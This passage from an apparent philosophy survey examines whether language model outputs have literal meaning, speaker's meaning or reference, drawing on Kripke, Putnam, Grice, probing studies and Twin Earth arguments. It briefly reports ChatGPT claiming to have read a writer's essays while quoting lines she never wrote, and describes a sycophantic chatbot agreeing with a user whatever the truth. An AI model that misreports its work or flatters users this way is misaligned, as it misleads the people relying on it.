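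Pronouns are a harder case, because "she" can refer to any number of people. Stone and Stojnić argue that conventions of discourse decide which one. Their example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". Listeners take "her" to be a mistaken reference to Reagan, even when the speaker obviously meant Thatcher. If the speaker's intention decided the reference, listeners would easily reach the sensible reading. This is a single example, and whether similar rules cover every pronoun is a large question in linguistics.

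To show how little meaning requires, they describe a bot that retrieves passages from a collection of texts and joins them with simple paraphrasing. Everyone would agree that the bot has no mind, but on their account its sentences have their usual English meanings. They add that critics of chatbots need this conclusion, because critics can call a chatbot's claim false only if it has its ordinary meaning. For example, when the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose among her essays, it claimed to have read every word but quoted lines that she had never written.

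### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the requirement that Stone and Stojnić reject. Their argument is about the literal meaning of a model's outputs, but it depends on what the model intends:

1. A use of an expression has a literal meaning only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. Therefore, their outputs have no literal meaning.

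They support premise 1 with ambiguous sentences. Sita mistakes something in the window for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that. Yet most people would say that her statement is false, apparently because she meant the animal. Stone and Stojnić's account also implies that it is false, but without mentioning intentions, because the word Sita selected from her mental dictionary was the one for the animal. The example shows that something about the speaker matters, but both accounts can explain it.

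Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue more generally that any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, so something must connect a particular use to one set of conventions. If someone says "There is something in the boot", she may mean part of a car, as in British English, or footwear, as in Canadian English, and her intention determines which. Intention isn't enough by itself, because she can't sensibly use "boot" for part of a car among Canadians who have no reason to expect it.

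Children speak well without any concept of a convention, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require speakers to have only implicit beliefs and intentions. An implicit belief is a system of internal units that correspond to the parts of something and vary with the properties of those parts. An implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. For example, Sita implicitly intends to talk about bats, the animals, if her concept of them leads her to say "bat".

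They give several reasons for premise 2, which denies that language models have even these implicit states:

- Software cuts text into frequent fragments, so the model loses information about which units carry meaning.
- The letters of "bat" have the same numerical code whichever word they spell.
- The same kind of network can process images, proteins or brain scans, and nothing tells it that its numbers encode language.
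- Training rewards only the prediction of tokens.
- If someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she draws on beliefs about the subway. A model, they argue, has no memories of either place and only has information about which tokens tend to occur together.

World-state findings bear on premise 2 because the definition of an implicit belief resembles a description of a state that a probe can read, and an implicit intention resembles a state that the output depends on. The point about "bat" is true of the code a token starts with but not of later activations, in which Feng and colleagues found that a country's name is linked to whichever person the text has paired it with. The last point is an empirical claim that researchers could test by looking for a map of the subway inside a model.

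Hattiangadi and Schoubye require implicit beliefs about what words mean, which the findings do not yet show. Most probes look for representations of a situation rather than of what words mean. A more relevant experiment would look for separate states for the two meanings of "bat", swap them while the model was continuing a sentence about a bat in a window, and check whether the continuation changed from wings to cricket. If it did, the model would have the correspondence and the causal connection that their definition describes.

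Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that any set of numbers has infinitely many interpretations. No probe can rule these out, because the experimenter supplies the labels. But patterns of activity in Sita's brain also have many possible interpretations, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to explain what determines the correct interpretation for her and not for the model. World-state findings can therefore weaken the case for premise 2, though a failed search for world states would support it only slightly. No finding bears on premise 1, which is about what meaning requires.

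### Replies to externalists and internalists

Externalists challenge premise 1. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that someone's words have their usual reference if the person acquired them by interacting with a community that uses them that way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark got the name from people who used it for the emperor, but she isn't referring to him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to borrow it. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention would have to be very slight, such as a general intention to take part in the linguistic community, and that they know of no clear argument that models can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a general intention doesn't determine which sense of "bat" a speaker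 means. Stone and Stojnić avoid the dispute by saying that the aardvark's owner has coined a new name with the same spelling.

Cappelen and Dever suggest that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model has one code for "Muhammad", although millions of people have that name. On this account, if most of the information the model associates with the name came from a famous boxer, it would refer to the boxer even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. Like the argument about "bat", this reply is weaker if the model's later activations distinguish the two men.

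Internalists hold that meaning depends on relations within a mind. For "and", the relevant relations are the rules of inference:

- from A and B taken separately, infer "A and B"
- from "A and B", infer A, and also infer B

Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant, for the sake of argument, that models follow these rules, but reply that an electrical circuit can have the same pattern, for example if its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. The pattern doesn't determine which logical operation the circuit performs. If high voltage stands for "true", the circuit computes "and", but if low voltage stands for "true", it computes "or". They conclude that "and" expresses conjunction only if the parts it joins already express something true or false, and they believe they have shown that a model's sentences don't express anything true or false. An internalist who thinks the joined sentences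 also get their meaning from their roles will reject that last claim, since it relies on the conclusion of the main argument.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to explain why people learn from a model's outputs if those outputs are meaningless. They say that readers pretend, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker wrote the text. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, readers take "bats" to mean the animals because that makes the answer relevant and probably true. They call the meaning readers assign in this way "ersatz meaning".

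They argue that derivative meaning is nothing more than this. A photocopy preserves the author's meaning because the copier leaves the text unchanged, whereas a language model rearranges its sources. They imagine a community that writes exactly the same texts as English speakers but means entirely different things by the words, to show that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English.

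This example is weaker evidence against Lederman and Mahowald than it may seem. A photocopier would also print identical pages in both communities, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. The example also changes what the words mean without making the training data less intelligible, since the people who wrote the texts understand them. The point about rearrangement is stronger, because it isn't obvious that a new sentence inherits a meaning as a whole when only its words and general structure come from earlier texts.

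### What the model itself means

Even if "The thief has the key" has its ordinary meaning, the model may not mean anything by it. On Paul Grice's 1957 account, to mean something by an utterance is to intend to affect an audience partly by getting them to recognise that intention. A chatbot would therefore need intentions towards its reader to mean anything by what it writes.

Stone and Stojnić doubt that current chatbots have such aims. Developers tune chatbots to produce text that human raters prefer, and raters can prefer certain wording regardless of what it conveys. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that she thinks it's P. A system tuned to agree might answer "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. It favours the word "yes" in both answers, although the word makes no sense in the second.

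Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, are more optimistic because they distinguish two kinds of intent. A system has semantic intent if its words come from an internal representation of what those words mean. Piantadosi and Hill think language models meet this condition. Pragmatic intent is planning what to achieve by producing a sentence. They think large models probably do this, in an implicit and less sophisticated way than people do. As evidence that models represent the current situation, they cite the 2021 study of beakers and text adventures.

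That study supports semantic intent better than pragmatic intent, because a model could track the thief and the key without aiming to inform anyone. A better test of pragmatic intent would look for a representation in the model of what the user already knows. Researchers could edit it to indicate that she knows about the theft, then check whether the model told her something else instead of mentioning the theft.

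On Grice's account, a speaker who intends to tell someone about the theft must represent the theft in some form. Interpretationism, associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, says that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well, so it doesn't require any particular internal state. Lederman and Mahowald use this view to argue that a model's apparent ability to invent names and use them consistently is some evidence that it has intentions. On this view, a world-state finding could explain how the behaviour comes about, but only the behaviour determines whether the model has intentions.

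### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. They point out that we could recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass, one bigger than a house, or one that ants made out of scent, so our idea of a stamp can't come from a list of the stamps we've seen. A stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it, and its meaning depends on its relations to payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards were invented, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them.

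Physics has similar examples. In

f = m · a

the equation doesn't fully define force, mass or acceleration, but it relates them to one another. Most people who learn it can say little about what force and mass ultimately are, yet their thoughts about the equation are meaningful. For Piantadosi and Hill, reference is one optional part of a concept's role, which can become richer over time. People had a meaningful concept of water before they knew that it was H₂O.

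On this view, we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell whether it has meanings. Its training data and architecture aren't enough. Whether predicting text can produce the right relations is an empirical question, and Piantadosi and Hill think the answer so far is a partial yes. Human concepts shaped the text, so the text contains clues to them, just as the movements of the moon contain clues to gravity. Piantadosi and Hill also cite mathematical results showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a complex system from measurements of a single quantity over time. These results show that a limited signal can preserve a lot of structure, but not that ordinary text does.

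World-state experiments give direct evidence about conceptual role when they show what a model treats as following from a state. In the beaker experiment, editing the activations to represent two beakers as empty made the models less likely to pour from them, which is part of the role of "empty". Experiments can also reveal a faulty role. Tang and colleagues found that when an instruction removed a hat from one box, a model often treated the hat in another box as gone too. In such a model, the role of "remove" only partly matches its role for us. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they claim only that models capture some aspects of human meaning.

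Even so, one finding reveals only a small part of a concept's role. To have anything like our concept of a stamp, a model needs lasting connections between that concept and many others. These connections are separate from the state of any particular situation, so a model could have them and still lose track of which stamp is on which letter.

Other critics accept that the relations exist but deny that they amount to meaning. *Why machines do not understand* (2023) argues that the relations between words come from people using language to talk about reality, and that in machines "inferential semantics is just syntax". Piantadosi and Hill can reply that this again assumes that meaning must come from contact with the world. The philosopher Robert Brandom's inferential semantics poses a different challenge, because it holds that meaning depends on the inferences a community's norms permit. *Do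 Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) uses his theory to examine language models. On this theory, how people treat a model's statements may matter more to whether they have meaning than the model's activations do.

### Programs as a test case

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, worked with programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Their version had five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. Each of the 500,000 training examples had five pairs of grids, showing the grid before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself, which was six to ten instructions long. The examples never showed the grid partway through a program.

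They trained a network with 350 million weights on these examples, starting from random weights, and then had it write programs for 10,000 new sets of grids. A program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the required final ones, and the network succeeded 92.4 per cent of the time. Its accuracy stayed at around 10 per cent for the first half of training, reached 25 per cent by three-quarters of the way through and then rose steeply.

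While the network was writing each program, Jin and Rinard ran the unfinished program on the five starting grids. They then trained probes to predict from the network's activations which way the robot was facing, how far it had moved from its starting position, and whether there was an obstacle in front of it. The table gives the combined scores as percentages, for the robot's current state and its state one or two instructions later. The last row gives the score for assuming that the true current state won't change.

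| Probe | Current state | One instruction later | Two instructions later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One intermediate step | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two intermediate steps | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Assuming no change | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

The more powerful probes do much better, which again raises the question of how much of the computation happens in the probe rather than the network. The evidence that the network represents future states is weak, because only the strongest probe beats the simple assumption, and only for two instructions ahead. Jin and Rinard also report that probe scores rose with program accuracy during the second half of training, with an R² between 0.82 and 0.90. But two quantities that both increase during training will often correlate, whether or not they are connected.

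Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the instructions to test whether the probe was calculating the robot's states itself. The activations might contain only a record of the starting grids and the instructions so far, which the probe could learn to run as a program. If so, a new probe should also be able to run the same record under different meanings, such as "move" turning the robot and "turn right" moving it forward. They kept the activations and the programs, recalculated the robot's states using alternative meanings, and trained new probes on those states. These probes were less accurate, as we would expect if the network encodes the results of the instructions under their real meanings. The comparison is fair only if the alternative meanings are no harder to calculate. Unlike the edits to Othello-GPT's internal board, this test changes the probe's labels and leaves the activations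 alone. It therefore supports the claim that the states can be read from the network, but it doesn't show that the network uses them to write programs.

The paper's wording became more cautious. Its first version, in 2023, had the title *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*. The version for a machine learning conference in 2024 refers to "program semantics" in the title, although it still has a heading that equates tracing a program with its meaning. The definition comes from the theory of programming languages:

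meaning(program) = the set of its traces on all possible inputs

A trace is the sequence of states a program goes through when it runs on a given input. This is a form of public-language meaning, because the definition of Karel fixes it for everyone. A program typed at random would have the same traces as an identical one written by an expert, so the network's programs would have this meaning even if the probes had found nothing. The experiment adds evidence that the network represents part of what its programs do, which is relevant to situation understanding and to the conceptual role of the instructions, but it doesn't show that the network means anything by a program.

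Jin and Rinard's result refutes the claim they set out to test, that a network trained only to predict the next token can't model what programs do. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller, whose concession about unit tests covers this case because every training example contained five pairs of inputs and outputs.

### Where the parties stand

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, offers a map of this debate. He separates inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns relations between words and the world or some representation of it. He then identifies five positions:

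- Language models have only syntax. He attributes this view to Searle and to Bender and Koller.
- They have inferential semantics but not referential semantics. This is where he places Piantadosi and Hill.
- They also have referential semantics, because the structure of their representations resembles the structure of the world. Søgaard has defended this view himself.
- They have referential semantics because they belong to chains of communication that go back to the things people talk about. He lists Cappelen and Dever, Mandelkern and Linzen, and Lederman and Mahowald here.
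- Only chatbots have referential semantics, because they learn from human feedback.

Søgaard objects to the last position by imagining a language model so good at dialogue that training on feedback changes nothing. The original model and the chatbot would then be identical, but on that position only the chatbot's words would refer. He prefers a sixth position that accepts both internal structure and chains of communication, with structure better suited to words for colours and chains better suited to names.

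Søgaard holds that a language model has inferential semantics if and only if it has acquired a world model. By this he means a network of concepts that covers much of everyday life, with connections people can recognise, such as that cars are vehicles. World states such as Othello-GPT's board and the robot's grid are too narrow to qualify, but Søgaard says that WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, can count as a world model. Anyone who accepts his test must either allow that a database has inferential semantics or explain what a language model adds by using its network to draw inferences.

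The map also combines questions about a system with questions about its outputs. Stone and Stojnić fit none of the five positions because they claim that chatbots' sentences have meaning and reference without claiming that chatbots understand them. Søgaard himself notes that Lederman and Mahowald are arguably agnostic about understanding. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are closest to the view that models have only syntax, but a rich world model would change their minds only if it also gave the model beliefs about what words mean and intentions to use them.

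The table sets out how each theory answers the necessity and sufficiency questions.

| Sense of meaning | Theory | Is a world state necessary? | Is a world-state finding sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-language meaning | Lederman and Mahowald: text inherits meaning from its sources | No | No |
| Public-language meaning | Stone and Stojnić: the system selects words with the right history | No, but the system must distinguish between words | No |
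| Public-language meaning | Hattiangadi and Schoubye: the producer needs suitable beliefs and intentions | No, but it needs states that represent what words mean and guide the output | No, because a record of a situation isn't a record of what words mean |
| Speaker's meaning | Grice: the speaker intends to affect an audience | It needs some representation of what the speaker wants to convey | No, because it may involve no aim towards an audience |
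| Speaker's meaning | Interpretationism: intentions explain the system's behaviour well | No | No |
| Conceptual role | Piantadosi and Hill: internal states have the right relations to each other | Only where a concept's role involves tracking situations | Only for part of a concept's role |
| Conceptual role | Søgaard: the system has a broad network of concepts | No, but it needs the network | No, because a single situation is too narrow |

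## Deciding whether a model's words refer to actual things

Suppose a language model outputs "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Kurt Gödel proved that, so the sentence looks false. But it can be a false statement about Giuseppe Peano only if the word "Peano" refers to him, and the model has only received his name as text. To decide whether it does refer to him, we need to know what connects a word with an actual thing, and whether that connection depends on anything inside the system that produces the word.

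### How a name reaches its bearer

A natural answer is that the connection runs through what the speaker knows. The philosopher Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, sets out this view, which Kripke attributed to Frege and Bertrand Russell. Competent users associate each name N with a description D:

N refers to e if and only if D fits e and nothing else (or fits e best)

According to descriptivism, someone refers to Barack Obama because she has information that is true of him and of nobody else. If descriptivism is right, evidence from inside a model matters a great deal to whether its words refer to things. A probe that recovered enough facts about Obama from the model's activations would come close to showing that its word "Obama" refers to him.

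Kripke argued against descriptivism in lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*. Mandelkern and Linzen adapt one of his arguments in their story about Luke, a logic student who knows about Peano only from one sentence: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The only substantial description Luke associates with the name fits Gödel. If descriptivism were right, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and he would be saying something true when he repeated the sentence. Yet it seems clear that he is saying something false about Peano.

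A descriptivist might look for another description that Luke could rely on, such as "the man whose contemporaries called him Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen answer with a variation on the story in which both men went by the name "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes and later generations gave them the names we use. Luke's word would still refer to Peano. Koch accepts that descriptivists are still working on replies, but this kind of argument has persuaded many philosophers to look for a different account of reference.

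In Kripke's alternative, someone first fixes a name's reference, for example when parents name a baby, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. In his example, a person at the far end of the chain may have forgotten where he heard of the physicist Richard Feynman, and may be unable to tell him from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann, but he still refers to Feynman when he uses the name. Kripke adds that people who pick up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from, a condition that has become central to the debate about language models.

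Hilary Putnam made similar points about general terms. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech and have the same beliefs about both. Still, if such a speaker points to an elm and says "This is a beech", she is wrong. Her word refers to beeches because of how English speakers have used it, and because she defers to people who can tell the trees apart.

Putnam's best-known case is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and seas is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and behaves like water in everyday life. Before anyone on either planet knew what their liquid was made of, speakers on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Mandelkern and Linzen deny that chemists changed the word's meaning when they analysed the liquid, because the chemists discovered that water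 is H₂O. These cases support externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker.

### What Mandelkern and Linzen claim

Ants at a picnic could leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence about Peano. A passer-by could read it, but the ants wouldn't have said anything about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's output is more like the ants' trail or Luke's text message.

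Sceptics compare the model to the ants because it has never met Peano or tasted an apple. They argue that it receives only forms, whose arrangement doesn't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke has no contact with Peano either. He differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. The model's training text comes from the same community, so its inputs are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of referential use". Neither Luke nor the model needs access to that history to refer to Peano. Luke even gets it wrong, since he thinks his word goes back to the person who discovered the proof.

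Mandelkern and Linzen claim that a model's isolation from things doesn't prevent its words from referring, and that the history of the text may be enough for them to refer. They don't claim to have shown that the words do refer, and they leave two conditions open.

One consideration is whether a model belongs to a speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen take models' ordinary conversation as initial evidence that they do, though further argument could overturn it. Someone might object that members have to draw the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Mandelkern and Linzen allow that this may be required, but they see no special difficulty in it for a system whose strength is connecting words with other words.

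The other is a minimal intention, which may be just an implicit intention to use the word as the community does. Luke has this intention and the ants lack it. His case shows that speakers don't need to intend a word to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, and children's speech shows that speakers don't need to think explicitly about their community. Anyone who thinks that intending requires consciousness, or goals of one's own, can deny that models have this intention.

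Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to converse, and one day he writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. They expect most people to say that he has joined our speech community and refers to Peano. The case is persuasive that isolation need not prevent reference, but it is less helpful about intentions, because Izzy is human and most of us will assume that he has them.

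On this account, a model's words can refer without the model having a world state. Luke refers to Peano although his one substantial belief about him is false, so a model could refer to Peano without storing anything accurate about his life. We can only call the model mistaken about Peano if we assume that its word refers to him. Lederman and Mahowald go further and allow that names refer even when they come from the n-gram model that draws single words at random, which has no world state at all. If Mandelkern and Linzen's critics are right about inferences, a model may need some internal organisation, such as treating Peano as a person and not a town, but that is still much less than a world state.

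### Two planets and one set of weights

Twin Earth also helps with the sufficiency question. Suppose that a laboratory on each planet trains a language model on everything people there wrote before anyone had analysed the local liquid. The two planets' histories ran in parallel, so the two collections are the same, character for character. The laboratories use the same kind of network, the same starting weights and the same order of texts. In its simplest form, each training step changes the weights like this:

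wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ, textₜ)

Here wₜ stands for the weights after t steps, L is the loss on the next piece of text, and η sets the step size. The new weights depend only on the old weights and the text. Both models start with the same weights and receive the same text, so their weights match after every training step.

A model's activations depend only on its weights and input, which are the same for both models, so every probe gives the same reading on both and every edit has the same effect. A probe that can tell whether the jar in a story holds water succeeds equally often on both planets. But no probe or edit can detect that the Earth model's word "water" traces back through generations of writers to H₂O, while the other model's traces back to XYZ.

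Any result is equally likely whether the model's word refers to H₂O or to XYZ, so no result is evidence for one over the other. The same is true of maps. A researcher on each planet could train a probe to read the location of "Paris" from a model's activations and check it against a local atlas. Both researchers would get the same coordinates and scores, even though the two models' words refer to different cities.

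The example shows only that internal findings don't settle which thing a word refers to, since both models' words refer to something. We need another case to show that a finding could hold when a word refers to nothing. Koch points out that if a random letter generator produced "Kripke was a philosopher", it wouldn't have produced an English sentence. Suppose a third laboratory trains its model on text from such a generator, which by coincidence has typed out the same collection. The third model has the same weights and probe results as the other two. On the externalist view its words refer to nothing, because no history connects them with anything.

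This coincidence is so improbable that finding a rich world state in a model would in practice be excellent evidence that people, or something people built, produced the training text. But researchers usually know where their training text came from, so they would learn little about its history from the finding.

Similar arguments have been published. Putnam made the original point about speakers, and Mandelkern and Linzen note that people on the two planets draw the same inferences from "water". Among versions about believers, the closest one about internal mechanisms is in *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021). It describes two people with the same internal computational organisation who have beliefs about different liquids, because one is surrounded by water and the other by a different clear liquid. Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply the idea to language models, using an imagined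 community of writers to argue that models don't inherit meaning. Their example also supports the narrower conclusion that if a model's words refer, the weights alone don't determine what they refer to. Someone who thinks that models do inherit meaning can accept this.

The Twin Earth comparison can be more exact for language models than for people. The human body is mostly water, so a person on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth can't be exact physical duplicates. Weights are numbers, so two models can have exactly the same ones. The argument is also compatible with some kinds of descriptivism. A descriptivist could say that "water" means "the liquid that fills the rivers around here". That description is the same on both planets but fits different liquids, because "here" depends on where the writers lived.

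### Whether training can replace an intention

Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question of intentions open. Koch tries to settle it by asking what Kripke's condition is for, while granting the sceptic's assumption that models have no mental states and therefore no intentions.

Koch thinks it plausible that people need an intention to refer when they first pick up a name. This could be an intention to refer to whoever other people refer to by the name. It can't be an intention to refer to a particular man, because that would require the speaker to know who the man is, and Kripke's theory was meant to avoid this. Later on, people use the name more or less automatically, and it is enough that they don't decide to use it differently. Koch concludes that something must connect past uses of a name with a new user's future uses, and that for people an intention makes this connection.

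Koch argues that training makes language models meet Kripke's condition for borrowing a name. A model that learns to continue texts as their writers did uses "Obama" in the same patterns as people who used it to refer to Obama. Kripke's condition excludes people who give a borrowed name a new bearer, such as someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon", and Koch says a model trained this way has no opportunity to do that. He accepts that this is a feature of current training, and that someone could build a system that departed from human usage.

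Koch extends the argument beyond names to paradigm terms, which are general terms that apply to whatever is of the same kind as certain actual samples:

x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the samples that people actually call "water"

If people can pass on words such as "gold" and "tiger" without knowing what makes something gold or a tiger, Koch sees no reason why training can't pass them on to a model. Some accounts also count social terms such as "money" among these words.

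Koch also considers a rival causal theory from Gareth Evans, who thought Kripke had trouble explaining how names change their reference by accident. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and Europeans came to use it for the island by mistake. Cappelen and Dever take from Evans the suggestion that a name refers to the main causal source of the information associated with it. Evans had in mind information held in beliefs and similar states, but Koch suggests that a model's counterpart could be its stored statistics about the words that surround the name.

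Internal evidence matters more on Evans's theory than on Kripke's. Suppose a model has merged its information about two politicians who share a name. To work out which of them the name refers to, we'd need to know what information the model associates with the name, which a probe might reveal, and where that information came from, which a probe can't reveal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of the many people named Muhammad is a problem for Evans's theory if a model has only one store of information per name.

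Koch's argument is convincing for ordinary cases, in which a model writes a sentence about Obama much like the sentences it was trained on. It is less convincing that training rules out departures from those uses. A user can tell a chatbot that "Napoleon" is her aardvark and then ask what Napoleon should eat. She will assume the answer is about the aardvark, and the model's training on texts about the emperor can't explain why it would be. Koch allows that a chatbot could pick up a name's reference from a user within a conversation. In that case the user's message connects the word with the animal, so the mechanism he relies on needs to include how the model processes its input as well as how it learned its weights.

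### A version of externalism made for machines

Cappelen and Dever accept externalism but think philosophers have built too much of human life into it. Kripke's theory involves pointing at babies and intending to speak as others do, and a computer does neither. They propose keeping the general pattern of the theory and replacing the human details.

Cappelen and Dever's example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that classifies loan applicants as high or low risk. Its programmers train it on old cases that they have labelled, and a scoring rule rewards it for matching the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that this training plays the role of Kripke's naming ceremony, connecting the output "high risk" with the property of being high risk. They reject probes as a way to find what a word is about, and call looking at internal computational structure for this purpose "just wrong-headed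 through and through". They compare a researcher who looks inside a network for its content with someone who examines a banknote's threads to find out why it is worth money. Elsewhere they are more cautious and allow that internal states may help determine what a word is about.

Replacing the human details leaves several choices about what determines an output's meaning. Suppose a programmer named Pat mislabels three reliable borrowers as high risk. The output could then mean "high risk" or "high risk or one of those three people", depending on whether the labels get their content from what Pat intended them to mark or from what the labelled cases have in common. The scoring rule may also matter, because some rules penalise extreme errors more heavily than others and so can lead a network to track slightly different properties.

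Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing the theory of reference under which people gain the most knowledge by interpreting the system. This makes reference depend partly on the people who use the system. Lederman and Mahowald object that such a theory is too permissive. They imagine a species of frog that croaks only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like "rain". A listener could learn from the croak that rain was coming, but the frog hasn't used an English word.

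SmartCredit also differs from a language model in how it is trained. Its programmers label every training case with the property they care about, while nobody labels the sentences in a language model's training text with what the words refer to. Any connection between the model's words and things has to come from the people who wrote the sentences, so it depends on whether the model can join their chain.

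### Replies from critics

Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history can't ground reference for a language model as easily as Mandelkern and Linzen suggest. He thinks their optimism depends on "naïve externalism", his name for the view that a word's history grounds its reference without any help from speakers' intentions, though he grants that they don't explicitly endorse it. He points out that Kripke made an intention part of every link in the chain through which a name passes from speaker to speaker.

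Ostertag also argues that history alone can't explain reference even for people. He relies on a theory of explanation according to which we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a difference between them. If John developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and José did not, a good explanation is that only John had untreated syphilis. Now consider two questions about "water" on Earth:

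- Why does it refer to H₂O and not to XYZ? Only H₂O played a part in the word's history, so history provides the difference.
- Why does it refer to H₂O and not to oxygen? Every sample of H₂O contains oxygen, so both played a part in the word's history, and history provides no difference.

Chemists use "water" more strictly for some purposes than for others. When they ask for water to keep a flask warm, tap water will do. In an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes, which are forms of an element with different atomic masses, they mean something more exact. One might try to repair the account by saying that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who apply "water" only to pure H₂O, but one would then have to explain which of the chemists' uses ordinary speakers defer to. Ostertag doubts that a naïve externalist can do so without mentioning what speakers believe or intend.

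This is a good objection to history as a complete theory of reference, but it applies to Luke and the rest of us as much as to a model. Presumably the people who introduced the word and the experts who maintain it determine that it refers to the liquid and not to the oxygen in it. A child who learns the word doesn't have to repeat that work, so it isn't obvious that a model would have to. The difficult question is what a model needs in order to inherit a reference that other people have fixed, and Ostertag's first point matters more here. He accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to a community, but he doubts that either condition holds. Koch argues, in effect, that training can do what deference does.

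Ostertag's objection does not undermine the example of the two planets, which depends only on the claim that history determines whether a word refers to H₂O or XYZ. He accepts that the externalist can explain why it refers to one rather than the other. If he is right that reference also requires intentions, and if models lack them, then neither model's word refers to anything, and the probe results are still the same for both.

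A more radical reply rejects the externalist account of how words refer to things. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, give this internalist reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, describing their opponents as holding that unbroken chains of use guarantee that "Peano" refers to Peano. The linguist Noam Chomsky, the best-known defender of internalism about language, observed that someone can complain that London is polluted and add that it should be rebuilt a hundred miles away. The first remark seems to concern the air over a particular place and the second something that could survive a move, so it is hard to find a single object that "London" names. On Chomsky's view, people rather than words refer, and a word gives its users a perspective for thinking and talking about things.

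An internalist of this kind can agree that the two planets contain different liquids and still deny that this makes the two words linguistically different. Such a theorist cares about how the system's internal concepts work, so findings about a model's internals become more relevant. But those findings would bear on whether the model has concepts like ours, not on whether its words are connected to actual things. Internalists think the second question rests on a mistaken view of language, even when it is asked about humans.

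### When a model invents a name

The history of the training text can't explain every case of reference, because models also coin names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe them using it. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Maximilien Robespierre. If GPT-4 followed the instructions, its training data doesn't use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so the name can't have inherited its reference from that data.

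Lederman and Mahowald also describe a harder case, which they call the novel reference problem. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts and then describes the picture using those names. The named parts didn't exist until the model drew them, so nobody could have written about them before. This is a problem for the view that models only transmit what people have already written.

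Human attitudes might still supply the reference in some other way, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- People who rate a model's answers in training may give its words a connection with things. But Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could also perform the task.
- The model's creators may have intended its words to refer, much as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures that nobody has thought of. But suppose that one team builds a model to measure the probability of sentences and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model's words referred.
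- The user may intend the new name to refer to whoever the description fits. But a random prompt generator could produce the same request by chance, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
- Readers may give the name its reference by how they interpret it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising of the four, but it needs some way to exclude the wind that writes in the sand and the frog that croaks "rain".

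The problem disappears if models have beliefs and intentions, because then they can introduce a name as people do, by intending it to refer to someone. Lederman and Mahowald find some support for the idea that models have these attitudes in interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They judge such an explanation by how accurate it is, how many situations it covers and how easily we can derive predictions from it. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may output that Lu teaches students and reads French. We could in principle explain this from the model's billions of weights, but it is far easier to predict by assuming that the model believes Lu is a historian.

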